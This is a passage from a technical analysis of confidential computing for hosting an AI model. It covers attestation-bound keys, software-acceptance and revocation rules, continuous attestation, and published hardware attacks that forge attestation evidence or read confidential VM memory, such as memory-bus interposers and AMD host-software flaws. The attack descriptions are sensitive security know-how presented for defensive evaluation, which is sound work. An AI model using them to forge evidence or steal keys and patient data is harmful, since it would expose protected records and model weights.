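Even with evidence about both the software and a key, the hospital can be deceived if the key is held outside the environment running that software. The operator could show valid evidence from an approved VM while keeping the service's TLS key on a load balancer outside it. *Key Attestation for Entity Attestation Tokens (EAT)* (Reddy, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) calls this a *key substitution attack*. Certificate authorities face the same attack, because a certificate request can combine valid evidence with a key from elsewhere.

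Their draft uses the same defence as against stolen tokens. The evidence includes a public key in a claim named `cnf`, and the presenter must prove that it holds the matching private key. The verifier rejects the evidence if the public key differs from the one used in the TLS handshake or the certificate request. A second claim, `key-attributes`, contains the four properties from the HSM draft and lists the operations the key may perform, but not the programs that may call it.

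The draft also covers platforms where separate components attest the machine and the key. The platform signs a token containing the key component's public key, and the key component signs a second token about the TLS key. The hospital can then follow the signatures from the chip to the TLS key.

This link closes the load-balancer gap, but only for the moment when the environment produced the evidence. The `key-attributes` claim is also only as reliable as the software that makes it. A program that keeps the key in its own memory may offer no way to export it and report `extractable: false`, yet an exploit could still read the key. The hospital therefore also has to know where the software keeps its keys.

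Two more drafts concern *workload identity*, the credential by which a running program identifies itself to other services. Novak, Deshpande and Birkholz (2025) want credentials that work only with a secret key, which only an authorised program can obtain (*Remote Attestation for Trustworthy Workload Identity*). In three of their four mechanisms, the program generates the key itself and uses attestation to get it certified. In the other, a key store releases the key after attestation.

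*Trustworthy Workload Identities WIMSE Profile for Replica Workloads* (Novak and Birkholz, 2026) describes how a key store can supply a signing key to a service that runs as many identical copies. The key store generates the signing key and a *wrapping key* that encrypts it. The service's owner sends the encrypted signing key and its certificate to the program through the operator's systems. The program then obtains the wrapping key by passing attestation, much as with Azure's secure key release, and uses it to decrypt the signing key.

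Every copy of the program holds the same released key, and the draft calls the consequence "break-one-break-all". If a model owner runs ten copies in each of four data centres with one signing key, an exploit in one copy exposes the identity of all 40. Giving each data centre its own key store and signing key limits the exposure to the ten copies there.

The draft requires that nobody, including the key-service administrator, can change the release policy once the key store has set it. However, an update that changes the attestation result then needs a new key.

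### What Confidential Space checks

Google's Confidential Space runs a container inside a confidential VM and gives it access to keys and data on the strength of attestation. Google's *Securing ML models and Intellectual Property using Confidential Space* uses a case close to the hospital's, in which a company protects its model from an untrusted operator. As Google's *Secure shared data in use with Confidential Space* describes, access depends on the workload's code, its environment and the account running it. The process has four steps:

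1. The program obtains an attestation token from Google's verifier.
2. It presents the token to a *workload identity pool*, a service that exchanges outside credentials for Google ones.
3. The pool compares the token's claims with the resource owner's conditions. If they match, the program receives an access token.
4. The program uses the access token to call Google's Cloud KMS.

The conditions can include an exact image digest, as in this example, which combines two conditions from Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*:

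```
assertion.submods.container.image_digest == "sha256:<approved image>"
&& "STABLE" in assertion.submods.confidential_space.support_attributes
```

The second line matters because Google also provides a debug version of the VM image, which never has the "STABLE" attribute. NCC Group (2025), a security firm that reviewed the system, warned that leaving out one of the image checks could admit a debug image. A model owner using a GPU also has to require the confidential mode "ON", because "DEVTOOLS" mode behaves the same way but switches off the protections. Confidential Space supports only one GPU per VM, so it cannot run a large model split across several GPUs.

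Confidential Space can make access to a signing key depend on a program's image digest, but the published examples do not make each signature depend on it. Signatory's *Google Cloud Platform Setup for Confidential Space*, a guide for a program that signs on behalf of other software, gives one image digest permission to encrypt and decrypt with a KMS key that protects the private signing keys. The program decrypts the signing keys and signs with them in its own memory, where an exploit could copy them.

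Google's *How to Transact Digital Assets with Multi-Party Computation and Confidential Space* describes a program that signs a payment by combining two halves of a private key, each held by a different employee. The example's conditions identify the program's image by its location and tag, such as "latest", instead of its digest, so different software under the same tag would pass. The sample image also lets the operator change the command that starts the program, and the code treats both employees as having approved the payment if their encrypted halves exist. The example is for teaching, but a developer who copied its conditions would have a weaker check than the platform allows.

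In a stricter design, the private key would stay in the KMS. Cloud KMS can create signatures with its own keys, according to Google Cloud's *Digital signatures*, so a model owner could give the approved digest permission to sign instead of permission to decrypt. AWS's attested calls don't offer this protection for signing. The weak point would be the access token from step 3. Cloud KMS receives this token, not the attestation evidence, so an attacker who stole it could probably request signatures from another machine until it expired, usually after about an hour. Model owners whose keys are outside Google Cloud may have to check the attestation token themselves.

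### The case against binding keys to software

Tying a key to a measurement is fragile, because a key locked to one version's digest stops working for the next version. Google notes that owners who use digest rules must update their policies every time they approve a new image. Software that the owner does not control can also cause a failure. For example, a Confidential Space image loses its "LATEST" attribute after about a month, so a policy that requires that attribute will lock out a normally running server as soon as its token needs renewing.

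The usual solution is to bind the key to something that changes less often than a digest. Google recommends requiring an image to be marked "STABLE", a status it normally keeps for about six months, and also accepts a signature from an approved publisher. Novak, Deshpande and Birkholz propose translating measurements into lasting descriptions such as "Payroll Application", which would stay the same through authorised updates and rollbacks. These approaches reduce failures, but the key then works for any version that somebody approves, as with AMD's ID blocks. The drafts are also incomplete. The 2025 draft has an empty security section, and Novak and Birkholz leave open how a verifier should tolerate harmless changes.

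Binding can also make a service go down when its verifier does. A server with a released key needs the verifier only when it restarts, and sealing removes even that need, as Novak and Birkholz point out. Using a doubly protected key in a remote service requires that service for every operation. Keeping the key in the same machine, as the SVSM does, lets the server use it without the network but ties the key to one VM.

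A subtler objection is that the verifier becomes a new party to trust. Novak and Birkholz accept this and count the verifier, the key store and the credential authority among the components the program's security depends on. Kolga and Albers reply that an SEV-SNP client can check evidence offline with AMD's published certificates. This removes the verification service, but the client must still trust AMD. A more general answer is to require a credential as well as attestation evidence. A dishonest verifier can then wrongly admit only callers who hold an accepted credential, and who could use an unbound key anyway.

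The objections are strongest when the model owner runs its own servers. Its staff control both the software and the credentials, so a non-extractable key with few authorised callers may be good enough, and frequent updates would make a digest rule hard to maintain. In the hospital's case, the operator can boot any software and use any credential stored on its machines. The measurement check is needed there because preventing the key from being copied would not stop the operator from using it with different software.

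### Limiting what a caller can do

Since neither protection stops an exploit in approved software, the owner also has to limit what that software may request. Something outside the program, such as the KMS, the HSM or the SVSM, has to enforce these limits, because an attacker who controls the program can switch off any limit inside it.

One way to limit misuse of a key is to narrow the operations it allows. If the key service signs any bytes it receives, an attacker can get a signature on anything. The service could instead build the message itself from the model's version, a hash of the answer and the current time. The attacker could still obtain signatures on false answers, but not on a software update or on an answer dated next month. TPMs already have a version of this in *restricted* signing keys, which won't sign outside data made to look like one of the chip's own reports, so software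 cannot use them to forge a report of the registers. Permissions can be narrower too. Google's example grants its program only decryption, whereas Signatory's guide also grants encryption, which an attacker could use to substitute keys.

A rate limit helps most when each use of the key exposes little data. Suppose the hospital's archive holds 200,000 patient records, and the program needs one decryption request for each. At 50 requests a second, an attacker could decrypt the whole archive in 67 minutes. At one request a second, the attacker could decrypt 7,200 records, or 3.6%, in two hours. The owner has to set the limit above legitimate demand in the busiest hour, and an attacker can use up the allowance to block real requests. A rate limit does almost nothing to protect the model's weights, because an attacker needs only one request to decrypt them.

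Short-lived certificates limit the damage from a copied key. After 24 hours, clients reject the key unless the attacker can renew the certificate. Novak and Birkholz note that a credential can also expire after a set number of uses, which would limit its total use whether or not the attacker copied the key. Renewal should require fresh attestation, but a program with an attacker still inside can pass because its launch measurement has not changed. The owner has to restart the VM from the approved image before renewing, and fix the bug before the attacker uses it again.

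## Updating, re-checking and revoking

The repaired version of a program can't use a key tied to the old version's measurement, so the model owner needs a rule that allows new versions and blocks flawed old ones. Another problem is that the launch measurement may be months old on a server that nobody updates.

### Three rules for accepting software

An *exact-hash* rule accepts only one build. On AWS the hash is PCR0, and on SGX it is MRENCLAVE, which covers the program's initial code and data. Only someone who can edit the key policy can allow another build.

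A *signer* rule accepts anything that a given party has signed. SGX records the signer's key in MRSIGNER, and AWS records the signing certificate in PCR8. According to AWS, a condition on PCR8 keeps working when the image changes, so the owner can ship a patch without changing the key policy. But anyone who obtains the signing key can approve a program that logs prompts, also without changing the policy. In 2024, Trail of Bits criticised AWS's instructions for having developers copy the private signing key to the rented virtual machine that launches the enclave, and advised signing offline instead. AWS tools can now also sign with a key held in KMS, which prevents copying, but the owner still has to control who may request a signature.

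A *log* rule accepts any build listed in a public transparency log. AWS's key policies only compare measurements with fixed values, so this rule needs a separate key broker that can check the log. The rule is weak alone because an attacker can add entries too, but it becomes useful when the broker also requires the right signature. Someone who steals the signing key must then log a malicious build before using it, and the model owner or the hospital can notice the entry.

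| Rule | Who can widen access | How to keep out an old, vulnerable version |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Anyone who can edit the policy | Delete its hash from the policy |
| Signer | Anyone who can sign, or edit the policy | Require a minimum version, or deny its hash |
| Public log, with a signature | Anyone who can sign and publish, or edit the policy | Publish a list of withdrawn versions, or require a minimum version |

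Rollback is the main weakness of the signer rule. If the owner has signed version 7, which has a serious flaw, and version 8, which fixes it, the operator can still restart version 7 because its signature remains valid. On SGX, the signer gives each program a security version number, and the verifier can require a number of at least 8. PCR8 contains no such number because it is a hash of the certificate alone, so the owner has to either add a statement that denies version 7's PCR0 or sign later versions with a new certificate and stop accepting the old one.

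A log has the same weakness by design, since nobody can remove version 7's entry. The broker needs a current list of withdrawn versions, but an operator who controls the broker's network could try to send it an old one, so the list should carry a date and expire. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues point out that with signed reference values in general, the verifier still has to choose which signers to trust and track revocations and updates.

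Owners can also apply different rules to different components. Under a 2026 draft framework from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, the platform's vendor sets the values for the kernel and the monitoring software. The customer sets the values for its own containers but cannot override the vendor's. A dishonest administrator at the customer could therefore approve a bad container but not a bad kernel.

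Tying the weights' key to an exact hash is usually worth the trouble. The model owner both builds the image and controls the policy, so each release requires only one more policy edit.

### One patch through a fleet

Suppose the model owner runs version 7 on 20 of the operator's servers and finds a flaw in the code that reads prompts. Under the exact-hash rule, the update goes as follows:

1. The owner builds version 8, and an auditor rebuilds it to confirm the hash.
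2. The owner adds the new hash to the key policy beside the old one. The hospital adds it to its own verifier's reference values.
3. The owner waits for the policy change to take effect, since Trail of Bits warns that updates to KMS are not immediate.
4. The operator replaces the servers two at a time. Each new server must attest, receive the key, load the weights and answer a test prompt before it takes real traffic.
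5. The owner checks which measurements are still requesting the key. On AWS, the log of each attested request includes the image's hash.
6. The owner and the hospital remove version 7's hash.

Containment Chamber's *Enclave Operations*, a runbook for a small project that uses AWS enclaves, follows the same order. The project's sample policy, in *AWS KMS Policy for TEE Auto-Unseal*, lists the current and previous hashes together. The runbook uses the same procedure for a change of signing certificate, which is expected only every few years.

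| Missed step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Adding the new hash to the key policy | Each updated server fails to obtain the key, and the service shrinks with every replacement |
| Giving the hospital the new hash | The new servers load the model, but the hospital refuses to send them prompts |
| Waiting for the last server before removing the old hash | An old server that restarts cannot load the model |
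| Removing the old hash | The operator can start version 7 at any time and receive the key |

The last mistake is the easiest to make because nothing stops working. All 20 servers run version 8 and the service looks fully patched, but an attacker who wants to exploit version 7 can still start it on the operator's hardware.

Version 7 can still obtain the key during the overlap, which lasts five hours if each pair of servers takes half an hour. An owner who knows that attackers are using the flaw may prefer to remove version 7 first. Servers that already hold the key will then keep running unless they restart, while servers that call the key service for every operation will stop.

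The operator could also reinstall an old firmware version with a known flaw and start the approved image on it. The owner should therefore raise the policy's minimum firmware version too, but only after the operator has updated the machines.

### Checking again while the server runs

Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, the MITRE draft, propose repeating attestation for as long as a server runs. MITRE wrote the framework with Fr0ntierX and Invary, two companies that sell software in this area. It divides the evidence into three layers:

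| Layer | What the check covers | When it runs | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The chip, its firmware versions and its debug status | At launch and at each repeated attestation | Pass or fail |
| Image | The kernel, containers and model files | At start-up and when containers change | Pass or fail |
| Runtime | The running kernel and the behaviour of programs | Every 60 seconds by default | Pass, alert or fail |

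If any layer fails, the whole server fails. An alert notifies the owner but leaves the server trusted, which is useful while the owner is still learning what normal behaviour looks like. The owner can also request an immediate check, for example after news of a new attack.

If a server sends no report for two 60-second intervals, the system treats the silence as a failure. The draft calls this a *dead man's switch*. Credentials that a server uses to identify itself to other services should last at most two to three intervals.

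Under these limits, if an attacker takes over the server just after a check and blocks all further reports, the server still counts as healthy for 120 seconds. If it renews a 180-second credential just before that time runs out, and nobody can revoke the credential early, access ends about 300 seconds after the break-in. At 50 decryption requests a second, the attacker can read about 15,000 of the hospital's 200,000 archived records, or 7.5%.

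A *lease* applies the same idea to a key, so the server loses access unless it attests again before the lease runs out. A key service can enforce a lease on a key that it never releases by refusing the next request. Once a key has been released, the lease only instructs the software in the VM to erase its copy, and an attacker who controls that software can ignore the instruction. The operator could also pause the VM or interfere with its clock, so that even uncompromised software fails to notice the expiry. The draft recommends revoking keys when a check fails, after which the workload "effectively becomes inert". This is true of a workload whose keys stay in the key service, but not of an inference server that already has the weights in memory.

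Runtime checks have to look for changes that a launch hash cannot show. At the kernel level, the draft lists checks of the table through which programs call the kernel and of the loaded kernel modules, along with deeper checks of the kernel's data in memory. At the program level, it lists checks of the programs started since launch and the network connections they open. The connection check would show a logging program sending prompts to an unknown address.

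The draft acknowledges gaps in its checks. The basic kernel checks miss attackers who attach code to kernel functions through Linux's tracing features, and the behavioural checks miss an attacker who stays within the server's normal pattern. Inference software is often written in Python, which can load code that the file checks do not record. The draft has no standard way to observe behaviour inside a GPU. It requires owners to disclose which checks they run and what those checks miss, but it reports no tests of how many attacks the checks catch.

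The checker runs inside the protected environment or at a more privileged level of it, because a check may examine gigabytes of kernel memory the owner would not want to send elsewhere. Only a signed verdict leaves the VM, so the hospital has to trust the checker. A checker with lax settings would sign a "pass" for a compromised server. The draft recommends including a hash of those settings in the evidence. Its design also sends verdicts to a public log, so anyone can compare them with what the server's owner receives.

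### Measuring the lower layers first

Most checkers depend on the kernel, which an attacker may control. The order of the checks determines how much this helps the attacker. Suppose an attacker took over the kernel last week and altered the inference program, and the verifier requests one check of each.

- **Program first.** The compromised kernel shows the checker a clean copy of the program. The attacker then restores the kernel, and the kernel check also passes.
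- **Kernel first.** The attacker has to restore the kernel before its check, then compromise it again before the program check, perhaps a second later.

*Principles of Layered Attestation* (Rowe, 2016) proves a general version of this result. If a system measures deeper components before the ones that depend on them, an attacker can hide a compromised component only by having recently compromised something that component's measurement depends on, or by having compromised something deeper still. Measuring in this order forces the attacker to be fast or to break a better-protected layer, but it does not make attacks impossible. The proof also assumes that an uncompromised measurer always detects a compromised target, which no real measurer does.

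The verifier also needs evidence of the order. Rowe notes that a TPM's signed report does not always show it, especially if an attacker controls some of the components that write to the registers. A compromised component can also alter a correct measurement on its way to the verifier. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024) gives algorithms that find every component with an opportunity to do this, and a method for rewriting an attestation procedure to minimize the number of such components.

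*Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (2026), by Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues including Rowe and Joshua Guttman, describes a complete system built on these ideas. The system filters messages passing from a restricted network to an open one. It runs on a Linux machine that measures its start-up software into a TPM, then repeatedly checks the running kernel before checking the programs above it. It also starts a new process for each message, so that a malicious message cannot corrupt the handling of the next one. A confidential AI service could parse each prompt in a new process, but the process that holds the weights has to stay running, so it needs repeated checks.

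One full attestation took 5.48 seconds on average, of which the kernel check took 5.05. With a check every 15 seconds, the machine processed 82,956 messages in ten minutes, compared with 84,060 without checks, a loss of 1.3%. The loss was larger for other workloads, such as 2.3% for compiling the Linux kernel. The test used an ordinary desktop with a software TPM and no GPU.

The system detected a standard malicious kernel module and altered versions of the filtering programs. But the team showed that a compromised kernel can switch off the Linux feature that verifies programs before they run. An attacker could then replace the kernel checker with a dummy that always reports success. The paper excludes attackers who tailor their attack to the checking tools in this way, and those who can compromise the kernel within seconds at a moment of their choosing. Its formal analysis found no other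 attacks within those limits.

#### Secrets that a short break-in can expose

Kolga and Albers cite the principle that attestation should not depend on secrets a brief break-in could disclose. Thomas and colleagues apply it to the key that signs the evidence. An attacker who copied this key from ordinary memory could restore the kernel and keep signing reports that the system is healthy for as long as the verifier accepted the key.

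The team therefore keeps the signing key in the TPM and locks it to the register values for approved start-up software. Other programs on the same machine could still request signatures, so the TPM also requires an encrypted key file that only the signing program may read. A brief kernel compromise could expose that file, so the system breaks the team's own rule. The team calls this a stopgap and asks Linux's developers for a way to tell the TPM which program sent a command.

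For SEV-SNP, the paper sketches a better arrangement that the team has not built. The kernel would run at privilege level 2 and the kernel checker at level 3. The checker could read the kernel's memory, but neither could change the other's. A separate program at level 1 would hold the signing keys, which neither the kernel nor the checker could access. Kolga and Albers use the same separation to protect a TLS key.

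Binding the signing key to approved start-up software makes updates harder here too, because when the approved configuration changes, the owner has to create a new key and revoke the old one or let its certificate expire. A TPM can instead accept a signed policy that names the new register values, which works like a signer rule. Thomas and colleagues warn against using one policy-signing key for several TPM keys, because an attacker could apply a policy meant for one key to another.

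### Taking back a released key

Suppose a check finds that an attacker has controlled one of the 20 servers. The owner can remove the server's access at once, and the MITRE draft recommends replacing the machine instead of repairing it. The replacement must pass its own full attestation. But the attacker may already have copied the data key that decrypts the weights, and the owner cannot erase that copy.

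AWS warns that rotating a KMS key does not rotate the data keys it has issued, re-encrypt any data or mitigate the effect of a compromised data key. KMS also keeps every earlier version of the KMS key until the owner deletes the whole key, so it can still decrypt the old data keys.

The owner has four possible responses, in increasing order of effort:

| Response | Effect on a copied data key |
|---|---|
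| Rotate the master key | None |
| Wrap the same data key under a new master key | None |
| Disable or delete the master key | None, but no server can unwrap the data key again |
| Encrypt the weights again with a new data key | The old key cannot open the new file, but still opens any copy of the old one |

An answer on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, also names re-encryption as the real remedy. It is much slower than changing a policy. Take a 500 GB file and assume that a trusted machine can decrypt and re-encrypt it at 1 GB a second:

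`500 GB ÷ 1 GB/s = 500 seconds, or about 8 minutes`

Distribution takes longer. If each of the 20 servers downloads its own copy over one shared link of 10 gigabits a second, which carries 1.25 GB a second, the transfer takes:

`20 × 500 GB ÷ 1.25 GB/s = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes`

Every server then has to load the model again, and the operator has to store both files until the last server has switched. If the measured image contains a hash of the *encrypted* weights, the new file also changes the image's measurement, and the owner has to repeat the whole policy update. A hash of the unencrypted weights avoids this, because those weights have not changed.

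KMS's ReEncrypt operation wraps a data key under a different master key without changing the data key. Trail of Bits notes that ReEncrypt does not support attestation, and recommends designing systems so that they never need to rotate their data keys.

Re-encrypting the weights may still achieve little. The operator has had the old encrypted file from the start, and nobody can prove that it deleted every copy. An attacker who works with the operator and has copied the old data key can always decrypt that file. The new key protects the next version of the model, which the attacker has not yet seen. Re-encryption helps more with patient records, because new ones arrive every day and the new key protects them.

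Nobody can reliably take back a released key, so the owner should limit what each key decrypts. If each model version and each day's patient records have their own data key, a stolen key exposes only that version or that day's records.

### Emergency access and policies that nobody can change

Strict binding can also lock out the people it is meant to protect. A verifier may be down for a day, or the owner may lose the source files needed to rebuild the only approved image. An attacker could also delete the master key. For that case, Trail of Bits advises setting a deletion delay long enough for staff to respond and alarms that go off when someone schedules a deletion.

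The model owner does not need emergency access to the operator's servers to recover its weights, because it can keep the original on its own premises and encrypt it again under a new key. For records that the inference program writes, the only copy may be encrypted. The owner can divide a recovery key for these records among five people so that any three can restore it. Those three could then read the records without passing attestation, so the hospital should know about them and count them among the people it trusts. It is safer to have the three people approve a recovery program with a published measurement, and to release the key to that program instead of to them.

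The same tension affects an unchangeable key policy that names one hash. It keeps administrators out of the hospital's records, but if the owner discovers a flaw in the approved program, the only safe course is to move the records to a new key, and only the flawed program can decrypt them. The owner therefore has to give the program, from the start, a function that transfers the records to a successor. Whoever can approve the successor can decide which software reads the records, which is the power the unchangeable policy was meant to remove.

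A rule that fixes the signer is less rigid. According to Trail of Bits, PCR8 lets an owner update the program while restricting who can edit the policy, but requires managing the signing key. This moves the power to admit new software from the policy's administrators to the people who can sign, which helps only if those people are fewer or better supervised.

Owners can soften the choice by setting different rules for removing and adding versions. Removing a version can take effect immediately, because at worst it interrupts the service. Adding a version can require two approvals, a public notice and a delay of, say, seven days, which gives the hospital time to inspect the new program or withdraw its records. AWS's key policies have no built-in delay, so the owner would have to run a key broker that enforces one. The delay also applies to urgent patches, so an owner under attack would have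 to shut down the vulnerable version and keep the service offline until the seven days had passed.

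## When the hardware's own evidence can be forged

Every rule for accepting software, however strict, depends on the chip reporting that software accurately. Since September 2025, researchers have repeatedly obtained valid signatures on evidence for software that was not running. In some attacks they stole the key that Intel's evidence depends on, which lets an attacker forge reports on any computer. In others they made a genuine chip sign a false measurement, which works only on a machine the attacker controls.

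### Attacks through the memory bus

A confidential VM's data is encrypted when it crosses the memory bus, which connects the processor to the memory modules. In three attacks, researchers bypassed this encryption by inserting an *interposer*, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Made public | Cost and time | Platforms | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
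| WireTap | September 2025 | Under $1,000; under 45 minutes | Intel SGX with DDR4 | The key that signs SGX evidence |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000; about 15 minutes | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | On Intel, the key behind SGX and TDX evidence; on AMD, a program's signing keys |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 in parts; minutes to install | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | On TDX, a false launch measurement and the memory of another VM |

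The WireTap team, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, took its key from a machine in fully trusted status, according to SecurityWeek. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes how the team then used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network and receive the secret seed that the network's members share. Secret Network is a blockchain that processes private data in SGX.

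Several of the same researchers then moved to DDR5, which current servers use. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, while they bought theirs on second-hand marketplaces. From a fully updated Intel machine rated `UpToDate` by Intel's checks, they extracted the processor-specific key that connects the Quoting Enclave to Intel's root certificate. With this key they could certify their own signing key and sign any SGX or TDX report without a TEE. According to the Ritual post, one forged quote with nonsensical measurements still verified at Intel's highest trust level.

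The team also ran GPU work outside any TEE and passed NVIDIA's check by presenting evidence from a GPU in a different computer. One of the applications was a front end for a language model, which is close to the hospital's case. The researchers did not need to steal NVIDIA's keys, because the link between the CPU's report and the GPU's report depends on measured software in the VM, and a forged CPU report can describe software that isn't there.

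Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that Intel's evidence is more exposed to these attacks than AMD's because SGX and TDX keep their attestation keys in main memory. On AMD, Chuang and colleagues extracted keys that a program was using inside a confidential VM, even with *ciphertext hiding*, an AMD feature that stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that interferes with memory instead of reading it. The attacker controls the host's software and needs one brief visit to install a board, after which the attack runs entirely in software. In TDX's default mode, the attack switched another customer's VM into debug mode, copied its unencrypted memory and then restored the original data. Each attempt had a 50% chance of switching on debugging, and the VM's attestation status did not change.

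They also started a VM of their own and replaced its launch measurement with a legitimate VM's. The TDX module then issued a valid report containing the false value. An operator could use the same method to pass off a version of the inference program that logs prompts as the legitimate one. This attack also works in TDX's stronger *cryptographic integrity* mode. The effect on SEV-SNP was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

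### What the memory encryption leaves out

WireTap and TEE.fail work because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Suppose the inference program keeps one field of a patient's record, either "yes" or "no", at a fixed address. Someone watching the bus sees only two ciphertexts there, say 7F and C2. Once they learn from one known case that 7F means "yes", they can read the field without the key. A program's secret keys can leak in a similar way if it handles them in small pieces that have few possible values.

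DDRop works because the processor does not check freshness, meaning whether the data it reads is the latest written to that address. If a program overwrites "version 7 approved" with "version 7 withdrawn" but the write never reaches memory, the processor later reads "version 7 approved", which still decrypts correctly.

Intel gave up stronger protection to cover more memory. SGX on consumer processors varied the encryption with every write but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. The server version supports up to 1 TB without that variation. Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine, so Chuang and colleagues expect the attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

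Some measures help in part. WireTap recommends putting enough randomness into each encrypted block and encrypting the signature inside the quote. Intel points customers to its cryptographic integrity mode, which adds protection against Battering RAM, a 2025 attack that tampered with memory addresses on DDR4 servers. But DDRop bypassed that mode with a forged measurement.

### Attacks from the host's software on AMD

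In 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published a series of attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP that need no interposer. The attacks run from the host's software, which the operator already controls.

| Attack | Made public | What the attacker must control | Shown on | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Hypervisor and the server's start-up firmware (BIOS) | Zen 5 | Forged reports; debug mode on a running VM |
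| BreakFAST | May 2026 | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Forged reports; debug mode on a running VM |
| Staleus | August 2026 | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Reading and changing the memory of an attested VM |
| Mior | November 2026 | Hypervisor, BIOS and a plug-in device such as a graphics card | Zen 5 | Forged reports; reading and changing a VM's memory |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | Hypervisor | EPYC server processors | A VM's register contents, including a disk key |

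The first four attacks interfere with the connections inside the processor. Fabricked and Mior stop the Secure Processor from properly setting up the table that records who may use each page of memory. Staleus makes the Secure Processor work with outdated data, and BreakFAST tricks it into changing protected settings for the attacker. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* gives Fabricked a 100% success rate. The ETH Zurich group, which calls this family of attacks XCA, reports the same rate in *BreakFAST* (2026) and *Staleus* (2026).

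Researchers testing the Mior attack copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM, and the chip then signed reports that described the harmless one. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) also reports that switching on debug mode worked in all 1,000 attempts. The attack requires a plug-in device, but that would not stop the cloud operator, whose servers are full of graphics cards.

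Skyfall, by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, recovers data that a VM leaves in the processor's caches, without forging evidence. The team obtained a disk-encryption key this way after altering the test VM's kernel to pause at the right moment, but argues that a real attacker could use a known technique to advance the VM step by step to that point. A key broker could therefore release a disk key to the right VM, and the host could still recover it.

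Other groups have found similar flaws. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes an attack from CISPA, a German research centre, that lets a host run its own code inside a confidential VM. AMD had released microcode fixes in 2025, before the disclosure.

These attacks do not directly apply to Intel. Staleus does not apply to TDX because TDX has no separate security processor as its root of trust. BreakFAST leaves open whether other manufacturers' chips contain comparable flaws.

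A host can also break into a VM without forging anything, if the evidence leaves out something the host supplies. The host gives each VM tables that describe the hardware, and these tables can contain small programs that the VM's kernel runs. An attack called BadAML uses them to read and change the VM's private memory. On TDX, the firmware can record the tables in RTMR0, the register that the example policy for Intel's token left out. A policy that ignores RTMR0 would not detect this attack. According to the Ritual post, Google Cloud published no signed reference values for these tables.

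### What one stolen key does downstream

Suppose someone with no connection to the operator buys a TDX server and extracts its key as Chuang and colleagues did. This person writes a quote that contains the approved measurements, the verifier's nonce and a hash of a public key they have just created, then signs it. The verifier's checks turn out as follows:

| Check | Result for the forged quote |
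|---|---|
| Certificate chain and signature | Pass, because Intel certified the stolen key |
| Revocation | Passes until Intel learns of the theft and revokes the key |
| Nonce | Passes, because the thief can sign a new quote at any time |
| Firmware version | Passes if the server was up to date |
| Debug flag and measurements | Pass, because the thief chooses the values |
| GPU state | Passes with genuine evidence from a GPU elsewhere |

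The verifier then issues a genuine token. The model owner's key broker compares the token with its policy and finds the approved measurements. Unless the broker also requires a credential that the thief lacks, it encrypts the key to the weights with the thief's public key. A hospital that looks only at attestation would send its records to the thief. The token's short lifetime doesn't help, since the thief can request another. Tying the evidence to the connection doesn't help either, because the thief holds both the session's secret and the key that signs the evidence.

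The theft also affects more than one customer, because every service that accepts any genuine, up-to-date TDX chip will accept the stolen key. Chuang and colleagues broke the guarantees of every application built on dstack, a toolkit for running containers in TDX. The Ritual post reports that a forged quote also passed on the test network of Automata, which checks TDX evidence for many blockchain projects. Targon, the network that rents GPU servers from anonymous owners, is the kind of system most exposed to this attack, since each owner has a machine to attack and a reason to attack it.

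Protecting the attestation key would still leave other secrets in memory exposed. In a separate test on Secret Network, Chuang and colleagues read a node's private key directly from its enclave, without using the attestation key. The private key gave them the master key that all the nodes share. The key that decrypts the model's weights also passes through the VM's memory.

### Whether the operator counts as an attacker

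Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their products' security guarantees. Intel cites its 2021 paper on the limits of its server memory encryption, and it did not plan to issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM. It kept that position in its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop. The exclusion doesn't cover the host-software attacks, and AMD accepted BreakFAST and Staleus as flaws within SEV-SNP's scope.

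The manufacturers did publish these limits in advance. Large data centres are also hard to get into, and the Ritual post describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical controls at Google's sites. An attacker would have to bring in equipment, attach it to a running server and remove it again, and several people would probably notice.

This defence works against a stranger or a single dishonest technician, but the hospital is worried about the cloud provider, which employs the guards. De Meulemeester and colleagues argue that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the provider. They list insiders, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways an attacker could get the necessary access. Their board also weakens the argument that someone would notice, since it takes minutes to install and does not slow the memory. The vendors' position is also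 narrower than that of the Confidential Computing Consortium, which includes basic physical attacks.

Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, takes a third view, quoted in the Ritual post. Glaze thinks it is a mistake to try to eliminate the customer's need to trust the host, because no security layer has ever been perfect. Glaze sees the technology as worth having because it makes it too expensive for anyone to compel a provider to disclose its customers' data.

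Attestation on current hardware protects the hospital well against a careless operator and against an administrator who has only software access to a patched server. It protects much less against an operator that decides, as a company, to attack its own machines. The model owner has more to lose to such an operator, because one successful attack could give the operator the whole model.

### Patch levels and revocation

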